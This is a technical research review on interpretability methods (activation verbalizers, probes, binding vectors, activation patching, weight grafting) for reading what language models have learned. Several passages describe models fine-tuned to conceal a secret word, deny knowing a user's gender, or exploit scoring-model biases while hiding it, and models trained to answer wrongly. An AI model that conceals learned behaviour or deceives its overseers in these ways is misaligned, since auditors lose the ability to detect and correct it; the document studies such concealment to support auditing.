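The strongest evidence that verbalizers can report what a target model learned comes from models trained to keep a word secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a different word without ever saying it. No model's secret word appeared in its fine-tuning data, and 90% of that data was ordinary chat, which should have weakened any general traces of the training. The researchers demanded the word from each model, took its activations on those prompts, and asked the oracle what the word was.

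The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Its own knowledge cannot explain this, because it was trained to read the original Gemma and not the fine-tuned versions, so it had no information about which word belonged to which model. If it had named the same word every time, it would have been right for at most one model in 20, or 5%.

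A related test has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some models had learned to answer as if every user had the same gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers asked such a model "What gender do you have on file for me?" and told the oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female". The oracle was right 97% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when they gave it only the last ten activations.

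*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* extends the secret-word result to natural language autoencoders and to more models. It covers four base models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The researchers took verbalizers trained on the base models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Over whole conversations, a verbalizer named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

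The same verbalizer described all three versions of a base model, so its own knowledge, like text inversion, cannot explain the different answers.

This does not show that the same verbalizers could name Gravos's favourite drink. A model with a secret word has learned one thing that matters in every conversation of that kind, so keeping the word active throughout is useful. The target model in the drinks test has learned 200 associations and must retrieve the right one when a name appears. The verbalizer must also report a word that matters only if someone asks about drinks. Another difference is that the verbalizer had already learned the word "moon".

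The researcher could find out which of these differences matters by changing one at a time. She might start with a model that has learned about a single invented person who likes an ordinary drink, then add more people, and finally replace the drinks with invented ones. If the scores fell as soon as she added the second person, the problem would be retrieving the association, but if they fell only at the last step, the problem would be the unfamiliar words.

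### Knowledge that both models have

The secret-word tests work because the verbalizer has not learned the secret. In other cases it has learned the same things as the target model, so it is much harder to tell whether a right answer came from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

#### Censored topics

One such case is the oracle that researchers questioned about subjects censored in China. The oracle was a copy of the Qwen model it was reading. The three prompts were about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When given activations, the oracle always distinguished these topics from ordinary ones. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well on most of the prompts, and gave more detail about what was being withheld on Falun Gong and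 the Uyghurs.

The researchers suspect that the oracle revealed censored information even without activations because its training on questions about hidden instructions had made it less likely to refuse. Its answers could therefore differ from the target model's even though both knew the same facts, and this difference might look like the discovery of a secret. A verbalizer that does equally well without activations may still use them when it has them, but its answers are not evidence that it does.

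*Universal Activation Verbalizer* used the same check on questions about short texts. With its activations removed, the trained verbalizer still did much better at classification than an untrained model, because it had learned what kinds of answer to expect. It remained much weaker at retrieving facts and summarising. The check is therefore most useful when run separately for each kind of question.

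#### The fictitious Oxford study

The same problem affects the autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about the fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of scoring models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training had taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and hide this. For nine prompts, the researchers applied the autoencoder to activations at the marker that opens the model's reply. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned biased scoring models more often as training went on.

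The activation may have contained the idea of a biased scoring model, which the verbalizer reported. Alternatively, it may have contained something less specific, such as an odd preference for chocolate, and the verbalizer may have supplied the study from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as autoencoder training eliciting knowledge that the model already had, which is compatible with both explanations. They also warn that a verbalizer may infer things that the activation does not contain.

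The autoencoder trained at a later layer gives the first explanation some support, because its output mentioned only individual biases. If the verbalizer simply produced what it remembered, it should have mentioned the general phenomenon at this layer too. Earlier work had also found signs of the general idea near the middle of the model but not at later layers. However, a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of ordinary text showed only individual biases, even at the middle layer. This may be because it had no memory of the study, or because sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts.

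Two further tests could distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the researchers would use the same autoencoder to read the original Haiku, which had never learned about the study. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, the verbalizer would be supplying that information. In the second, they would read the trained version with an autoencoder that started from the original Haiku. They report that autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully, and such transfer worked in the secret-word experiment.

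The distinction matters when an auditor wants to say what the model was representing at a particular moment, for example whether its activations represented the study when it recommended chocolate. It may not matter much when the auditor is first finding out what the model has learned. If a copy of the model names a strange study, the model has learned about the study, whichever copy the information came from. Agents that used this autoencoder could identify the cause of Haiku's behaviour without seeing its training data.

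#### Conclusions the target model never drew

A verbalizer can also draw conclusions that the target model has not drawn, even without knowing any extra facts. Anthropic's summary of the Activation Oracles work gives the example of a target model that has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might infer this from those clues. Its answer would be correct and would depend on the activations, even though the target model had not reached that conclusion.

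A verbalizer may infer an attribute from other information in the activations. Removing the activations or using an untaught target model would not necessarily expose this, because the clues are in the activations. Assigning attributes arbitrarily prevents such inference. For example, a verbalizer cannot work out that Gravos's favourite drink is brulvane from other information about him in the activations, but only if his other attributes are independent of the drink and the biographies do not connect them.

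### Matching results to their likely source

The table below assumes that the target model recalls the facts when asked and that the labels are balanced. A single pattern can be misleading, so the last column gives a check to help confirm it.

| Pattern of results | Likely source of the right answers | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The answers fit the name, even when the target model has learned something else | Prior knowledge, in either model | Use invented names |
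| The score is the same when the target model has never learned the facts | The verbalizer's own knowledge, or guessing | Test people the verbalizer has never learned about |
| The score is the same without activations | The verbalizer's own knowledge, or clues in the question | Remove the clues and use facts that are new to the verbalizer |
| The score falls sharply when only one attempt counts | Repeated guessing | Count the different labels named for each person |
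| The score is the same against reshuffled tables | Common labels, or traces of the training topic | Compare people who have different attributes |
| The score is zero in free answers but above chance with a list | Probably the taught association, which the verbalizer cannot name unaided | Repeat with the untaught target model |
| The score is at chance with a list, but a probe succeeds on held-out names | None: the verbalizer cannot use information that is present | Teach both models the labels before they are separated |
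| The score is at chance with a list, and a probe fails too | None: the association may be missing from these activations | Read other layers, tokens and sentences |
| With the same text and verbalizer, the answers follow whichever table the target model learned | The taught association | Repeat with a new random assignment |

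## Associations given in the prompt

Teaching a model 200 people's favourite drinks takes thousands of texts and many hours of computing, and each new random assignment requires training again. Researchers can avoid this training by stating the facts in the prompt, as in "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." They draw a new random pairing of people and countries for every prompt, run an ordinary model on it, and try to read from the activations who lives where.

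Prior knowledge can't help the target model or a verbalizer identify an association given in the prompt, because the association can change from one prompt to the next. For example, the next prompt may well put Alice in Thailand. The researcher can therefore use ordinary words and avoid the difficulty verbalizers may have with invented ones like "Veloria". Each prompt is also an independent draw, so she can run thousands of trials.

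But the answer is in the prompt, so text inversion can explain any success. Shuffling the pairs doesn't rule this out, because it changes the text and the right answer together. Success on this test is therefore poor evidence that a method can read what a model has learned. The test is much better for studying how a model represents the association between two things.

This test differs from the one with taught facts in its chance level and in where the researcher has to read the activations. With two pairs in the prompt, a method that recovers both countries but not who lives in which is right half the time, so the chance level for $K$ pairs is $1/K$, however long the full list of countries. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at "Alice" cannot contain "France", which comes later. The researcher has to read at "France" or after it, for example at the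 end of a question about Alice.

### Binding vectors

When a prompt mentions two people and two countries, the model needs a way to mark which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an account of how models do this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, and most later work builds on it. They mainly studied LLaMA-30B. They gave it sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by one about Bob and Thailand, and asked it which city each person lives in.

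In their account, the activation at each name or country is the sum of a vector for the word and a binding vector for the pair it belongs to:

$$h_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_1 \qquad h_{\text{France}} = g(\text{France}) + c_1$$
$$h_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2 \qquad h_{\text{Thailand}} = g(\text{Thailand}) + c_2$$

The model treats $b_1$ and $c_1$ as a match, and likewise $b_2$ and $c_2$. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose binding vector matches his. If this is right, exchanging the binding vectors of the two countries should exchange the answers:

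1. Over 500 samples with varying names and countries, average the difference between the activations at the second and first country. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves an estimate of $c_2 - c_1$.
2. Add this difference to the activation at "France" and subtract it from the one at "Thailand". The activations are now $g(\text{France}) + c_2$ and $g(\text{Thailand}) + c_1$.
3. Ask where Bob lives. His activation still contains $b_2$, which now matches France, so the model should answer "Paris".

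Feng and Steinhardt did this for the countries, the names, and both at once. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer the text supports.

| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both restored the original matches, so the model answered correctly again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the exchanged vectors to answer, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

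Binding vectors estimated from one task also work in tasks about other subjects. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding vectors, and accuracy fell to about chance. They then added vectors estimated from a task about coloured shapes, which raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for vectors from the original task. They found the same mechanism in all the larger Pythia and LLaMA models they tested, but they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

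### Propositional probes

If this account holds, an ordinary probe at "France" could identify the country but might not identify Alice, because the activation only needs to mark the pair. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore reads the words and the pairing separately. Its prompts describe two people, each with a random country, occupation and favourite food. The target model is Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

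Individual words are relatively easy to identify from the activations. For each country, the researchers average the activations that represent it and subtract the average for all countries to get a vector. They label each token with the country whose vector has the highest dot product with the token's activation, or with no country if every dot product is below a threshold. They do the same for names, occupations and foods.

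To find the directions that carry the pairing, they start by moving the binding vectors of the two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess between the two answers. They then consider small changes, $x$ to the activation at a name and $y$ to the activation at an attribute, with opposite changes to the other pair. If $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives

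$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

shows which combinations of changes make the model pair the two words again. The 50 most important of its 5,120 dimensions are enough to exchange pairings. The binding score of two tokens $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t) = h_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} h_t$$

where $U$ contains these 50 directions and $S$ their strengths. The method assigns each country, occupation and food it has found to the name with the highest score.

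The researchers built the probes with simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories containing the same kind of facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the results with the target model's own answers and repeated the test with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the prompt. Each score is a Jaccard index, which is the number of correct facts returned divided by the number of distinct facts in the returned and true sets combined.

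| Text | Probes | Model's answers | Probes, with the instruction | Model's answers, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The probes got all six facts right for 97% of the template texts, 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish stories. They depend on the 50 binding directions to match attributes to people. When the researchers replaced these with random directions, the Jaccard index on template texts fell to 0.33. A method that gave every attribute to the same person would get the same score, with three facts right, three wrong and three missing.

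The instruction barely affected the probes, so they do not just reproduce the model's answers. The result was similar but less clear when Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers scored 0.00 and the probes 0.68. Probes could therefore help monitor a model whose answers are unreliable. These results don't rule out text inversion, though, because another copy of the model could output the same facts if given the stories without the instruction.

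With three people in the prompt, the binding scores did not clearly separate the second from the third. The probes also need a list of possible values for each attribute, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this makes them far from an open-ended method that could discover unexpected facts.

### Lookbacks and order of mention

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how models find the matching word. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee, and asked what a character believes a container holds. In their account, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, then answers in two steps called lookbacks. In each lookback, a later token carries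 a pointer, and attention brings forward the information stored at the earlier token with the matching address. One lookback uses the character and object to find whether the drink is the first or the second, and the other retrieves the drink itself.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a second story, which had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, and put it into the original story. The right answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the second. With activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the activation evidently represented "the first drink". With activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had retrieved the word. The same pattern appeared across 80 stories.

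The choice of layer matters because a probe trained to name the drink at the last token could fail between layers 34 and 52, even though the model is about to answer correctly.

In long lists, order alone is not enough for a model to retrieve a paired word. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models also use the name the word is paired with and a direct pointer to the word itself. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea" and ends with a question about Tim. The researchers replace the activation at the last token with one from another prompt, which ends with a question about Ann. In that prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie. If the new activation carries a position, the answer becomes "jam", which is second in the original list. If it carries the name Ann, the answer becomes "ale". If it points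 directly to the answer word, the answer becomes "pie".

In lists of 20 pairs, position controlled the answer for pairs at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

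Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, showed that the order of the facts matters rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The activation at the end of a question about her resembled the average for questions about second facts in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Zhou also averaged the change in this activation when a question switches from one fact to another, and added that average to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. This changed the answer to match the intended fact 84% of the time in a Qwen model, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model. Random vectors almost never did. Given the lower figures, other mechanisms may also be involved, such as those that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

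Researchers using this kind of prompt should therefore randomise the order of the people as well as their attributes, and report accuracy separately for each position. Otherwise, a method that works only for the first person listed could look better than it is.

### Reading away from the words that state the fact

Text inversion is always possible here, but some designs exclude its simplest forms. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight random pairs of a noun and a task, then 64 random tokens, then the question "The task for [noun] is:", using one of the eight nouns. They trained a logistic probe to read that noun's task from the activation at the end of the question. To check that the probe was not just detecting which tasks the prompt contained, or which came last, they kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that relied on such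 clues would be right 12.5% of the time, while the average across 16 models was about 50%.

The probe was also right in about 32% of the cases where the model was wrong. In a similar task, pushing the activation toward the probe's answer whenever the probe and the model disagreed raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average across eight models. So the activation often contained the right pairing when the model failed to use it.

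Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, went further by hiding the sentences that state the facts. Their prompts say which item is in each box and then give an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which names no item. When the model reached the question, they blocked its attention to everything except the instruction. It could then use only the keys and values at the instruction's tokens, which are vectors that attention computes from the activations. Unmodified models named the right item at most 6% of the time. After they trained a small set of added weights that were active only at the question and answer, three models got 75% to 100% right. The added weights were inactive while the model processed the instruction, so the information was already in those keys and values.

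These results are a reason not to conclude too much from an untrained reader's failure. They also show that activations at tokens that don't name an attribute can still contain information about it. However, the item's name appeared earlier in the prompt and attention carried information about it forward, so the information still came from the text.

Models also do not store every fact at every later token. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a 2026 study of similar prompts about boxes, probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the last token. A researcher should therefore ask about one person and read the activation at the end of the question, where predicting the answer requires that person's attribute.

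### Familiar words in an arbitrary arrangement

A prompt can also establish associations without stating them. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They generated a long sequence by moving repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence. To predict the next word, the model had to learn which words were neighbours.

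The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages in two dimensions. With enough text, the plot looked like the grid. When they arranged words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but at almost opposite points by layer 26, as in the ring. To measure the effect without relying on plots, they calculated

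$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity falls as neighbours' activations become more alike. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions started to improve rapidly.

The old meanings can remain alongside the new arrangement. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the model learned to follow the new order, but the two main directions of variation in its activations still showed the usual order of the week. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions, so someone who looked only at the first two would have missed it.

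The order of words in the prompt could explain part of this result more simply. Neighbours on the grid also follow each other in the sequence, so if attention mixes each word with the one before it, neighbours' activations will become more alike even if the model has no map of the grid. Park and colleagues did rule out one simple account of the model's predictions, that it copies a neighbour as soon as it has seen the current word once or twice before, because its accuracy rose along a different curve than this copying would produce.

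In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer open models, again found the grid in the activations, and tested whether the models could use it. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the sequence directly, but did much worse when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both cases.

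In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" and had to apply it to a new word. At best, they answered correctly about 40% of the time on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is largely inert, meaning one can read it from the activations but the model hardly uses it for other tasks.

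### Choosing between the prompt and training

Stating the facts in the prompt is better for studying how a model tracks who has what in a text. It also suits work that needs many random assignments, such as comparing layers or finding errors in a new probe. Testing whether a method can read what a model has learned requires training the model on the facts. Feng and Steinhardt note that a pairing stated in the prompt has to be in the activations, whereas a fact learned in training is in the weights. The model may use different mechanisms for the two, so a method that works for one may not work for the other.

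A researcher who intends to train a target model can still start with the prompt. She lists ten invented people and their drinks, adds a sentence that mentions only Gravos Brixuna, and gives a verbalizer the activations from that sentence. She should also ask the model about Gravos, to check that it has kept track of the pairs. If the verbalizer can't pick his drink from a list of the ten, she should try other layers, other tokens or a better verbalizer before training the target model. If the verbalizer succeeds, it can at least use information about a drink that the sentence doesn't mention. It may still fail after training, because the target model will then have to retrieve "brulvane" from its weights instead of from earlier in the prompt.

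## What a successful read-out shows about how facts are stored

Suppose the test with taught facts works. A probe names the drinks of held-out people far more often than guessing would, and its score falls to 10% on the copy of the target model that learned reassigned drinks. The researcher could then make four claims about how language models store facts, each needing more evidence than the one before it.

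| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The drink can be decoded from the activation at the name | A read-out beats chance and follows whichever table the target model learned |
| People who like the same drink share a pattern in their activations | A simple probe works on held-out names |
| The model uses this pattern when it answers | Changing the pattern changes the answer as expected |
| The model stores real facts in the same way | The same tests succeed with facts from ordinary training |

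A linear probe's success on held-out names supports both of the first two claims. If the probe fails, that is mainly evidence against a shared pattern, because the target model may encode brulvane differently for each person and still recall it.

The probes trained by Li and colleagues support these two claims for favourite foods and, less firmly, for drinks and sports. Li and colleagues did not test whether the target model uses the information the probes found.

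### Facts at the person's name

The most detailed evidence on when facts become decodable comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which used a much larger set of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen independently at random. Each worked in the city where their employer has its headquarters. A program wrote six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

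The researchers trained a small model from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also been trained on.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the texts almost perfectly but could hardly answer any questions about the other half. A larger model that had read each biography 1,350 times also failed. More varied biographies solved the problem:

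| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe. Each combines a linear classifier on the model's last layer with a small trainable adjustment to the vectors for the input tokens.

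Position probes read the model's activations just before each of the six attributes in a biography and predict all the attributes that have not yet appeared. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probes before earlier attributes got the employer right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, while the probe just before the employer's name was right almost every time. The model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT, so works at Meta" instead of linking the employer to the person. When the model was trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe before the first attribute predicted all six almost perfectly.

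Query probes read the model's activations when the input is only a person's name, much as in the drinks test. Across the training sets, the probes' accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. When the probes could decode an attribute from the activations at the name, the model could learn to answer questions about it.

A probe that only memorised names would have done about equally well on every version of the model, because the people were the same. The differences in the probe's performance must come from how each version stored the facts.

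The order of the attributes matters as well as the wording. In another version of the biographies, the university always came before the field of study, and the probes predicted the field much better once the model had read the university. If the invented biographies always mention Veloria before brulvane, a target model may learn to retrieve the drink from the country. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" mentions no country, so a probe could fail even though the model recites the biographies correctly. The researcher should therefore vary the order of the attributes.

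#### Learning from other people's biographies

Varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", to the training data, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The model had evidently learned a way of storing biographies that it also applied to people with only one biography each.

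The PersonaQA models were trained on 500 texts about each person, yet the best probe scored only 38% on held-out names. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes had far more people to learn from, read the last layer instead of layer 15, and could adjust the input vectors. Any of these might explain the difference in results, so the low PersonaQA scores are only weak evidence that fine-tuned models store facts less regularly.

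#### What later work adds

Zucchet and colleagues write that earlier research found that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. Allen-Zhu and Li write that other researchers have confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

But fine-tuning does not always bring out a fact that a model has stored. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very simple model, that fine-tuning need not revisit every fact but must cover enough of the ways the original training texts expressed facts. With too little coverage, stored facts can remain inaccessible. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored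 the right one. A wrong answer about Gravos is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned about him.

### Facts that a model can build on

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied whether models can use stored facts to learn something new. They took real relations, such as the one between places and continents, and gave each answer a random label, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on sentences such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", without explaining the rule, and tested it on places it had not seen during fine-tuning. A model that says "crab" for Munich must be using what it knows about where Munich is.

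They did this with 70 relations and 11 models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the activation at the name, and how well the model recalled that answer when prompted. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92. For recall, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after they controlled for the probe's accuracy.

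Mehri and Schütze call facts "inert" if a model can recall them but cannot build on them in this way. The models' errors were also related to the probe's guesses. When a model chose the wrong label, the original answer behind that label was among the probe's top three guesses for that place 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors. It was among the model's own top three answers 11.5% of the time, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

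The researcher could borrow this design. After teaching the biographies, she would assign an animal to each of the ten drinks, fine-tune the target model on the animals matching 100 people's drinks, and test it on the other 100 people. If the model does well, it can use the drinks for more than answering questions about drinks. But a correlation between a probe's accuracy and later learning does not prove that the model uses the pattern the probe reads. To show that, someone would have to change the pattern and check whether the model's answers change.

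### Exchanging activations between two people

A successful read-out does not show that the model uses the information, so researchers also need to test what happens when they change the activations. In *Slot Machines* (2026), a prompt listed characters and their traits, and probing experiments suggested that Alice's trait could be decoded from the activations at Bob's name as well as at her own. The researchers then inserted activations from a prompt in which Alice had a different trait. Inserting them at Alice's tokens made the model more likely to report that the new trait was present. Inserting them at Bob's had almost no effect, so the model did not seem to use the information there for this question.

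This kind of exchange is called activation patching, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers apply it to anything from whole layers to single neurons. For the drinks, it could work like this:

1. Give the target model "Gravos Brixuna's favourite drink is" and "Thexyx Wyryx's favourite drink is". Check that it answers "brulvane" and "Valley Wine".
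2. Save the activations at the tokens of Thexyx's name, after one layer.
3. Run the sentence about Gravos again and replace the activations at his name, after the same layer, with the saved ones.
4. See whether the model now answers "Valley Wine".

Exchanging the activations at two names is simplest if both names have the same number of tokens. If the model's answer changes, something in the activations at the name controls it, but those activations may not encode the drink. In an early layer, they may only identify Thexyx, and the model may retrieve the drink later. In that case, the researcher would learn little more than she would by typing the other name.

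It is more informative to change only the pattern that drinkers of the same thing share. If $\bar{h}_{\text{brulvane}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{wine}}$ are the average activations of the other people who like each drink, she can replace Gravos's activation with

$$h' = h_{\text{Gravos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{brulvane}} + \bar{h}_{\text{wine}}$$

The exchange leaves most of what identifies Gravos in place. If the model now answers "Valley Wine" but still says that he comes from Veloria, it is probably using the shared pattern. Feng and Steinhardt used the same logic when they exchanged binding vectors for facts in the prompt. An average over about 20 people still contains traces of their particular names, so the researcher should repeat the exchange with averages over random groups of the same size. These averages should not produce the same change.

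The check on the country is important because a change in the activations can shift answers too broadly. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded how a model's activations change when one real name replaces another in a question, then added that change to the activations for a different question. One example replaces SLIB, a piece of software, with JDeveloper, which Oracle developed in Java. The right change should favour "Oracle" for a question about the developer and "Java" for a question about the programming language.

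In small Qwen and Llama models, the transferred change reproduced a good part of the overall shift in the answers' probabilities, reducing the error by 45% and 49% compared with predicting no shift. However, it mostly reproduced the part of the shift that the two questions had in common, such as a move toward "Oracle" in both. It did not reliably reproduce the part that moved each question toward its own answer, and for Llama the error on that part grew by about 11%. A researcher who asked only about the developer could have mistaken this for a successful transfer of the fact.

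### Using the taught weights at selected tokens

Replacing an activation also erases everything the model had computed at that point. As Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out, this makes it hard to tell whether a part of the model retrieves a fact or just passes on what an earlier part retrieved. They exchanged weights instead. They fine-tuned four models on sentences about invented films and the actors in them, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights switched on only for certain tokens. For a part $c$ of the model and a token $t$, the weights are

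$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where the researchers choose each $\gamma_c(t)$.

The models had to name an actor's co-star. Switching on the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fully fine-tuned model's performance. Switching them on everywhere except in those two places restored almost none. (An answer counted if the right token was among the model's top five.)

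In some cases, the model needed the new weights at only one of the two places, the name or the last token, to recall the fact. With the new weights only at the name, the model could add the fact to the name's activations, and the original weights could then use it to produce the answer. The model could also retrieve the fact with the new weights only at the last token, even though it had processed the name with the original ones.

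This second route may explain much of the gap in PersonaQA, where the target model recalled nearly all of the favourite sports but a probe at the name missed most of them. If the model retrieves the sport mainly at the last token of a question, a probe may have little to detect at the name. Li and colleagues used a Llama model, and retrieval at the last token was much stronger in the Llama and Gemma models than in the two older ones.

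For a more direct test, the researcher can switch on the taught weights only at the tokens of "Gravos Brixuna", use the untaught weights everywhere else, and ask for his drink. If the model answers correctly, the activations at the name contain the drink in a form that the untaught weights can use, which is stronger evidence than a probe's score. The untaught model must already be able to produce the word for the drink, so the researcher should use ordinary drinks or start from a model trained on the invented words but not on the people.

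### Where the facts are stored

The three researchers who built propositional probes also studied how a taught fact combines with older knowledge. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although no training sentence stated this.

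In their account, three groups of components make this possible. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the prompt so that it activates the stored fact, and downstream components turn the result into an answer, here from Tokyo to Japanese. To find the informative components, the researchers take the original model, give one component $C$ its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$, and measure how much the score $R$ for the right answer improves:

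$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

For John Doe, the most informative components were MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. The study also tested facts used in the second step of a reasoning chain. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. For these facts, the most informative components were MLPs in the late layers, at the last token.

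Feng and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so that those layers could not store anything new. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is the top rank.

| Layers frozen | Taught: John Doe lives in Tokyo | Taught: John Doe is mayor of Tokyo | Inferred: language of his city | Inferred: mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
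| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the taught facts perfectly whichever layers training could change, but it could draw only some conclusions from them. With the first 24 layers frozen, it still recalled that John Doe lives in Tokyo but could no longer work out which language people speak there. A recall test would miss this difference, but a probe at the name in a middle layer might detect it, because the model could not have stored the new fact in those layers.

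Feng and colleagues also found that models need training to draw a particular kind of conclusion. They assigned a random animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the "dax" facts first, or both kinds of sentence together, could later draw the same kind of conclusion about new people. Models that learned the "wug" sentences first did much worse, even though they were trained on the same texts. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use a stored fact when it is trained on a consequence of that fact after learning the fact itself.

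### Facts that work in only one direction

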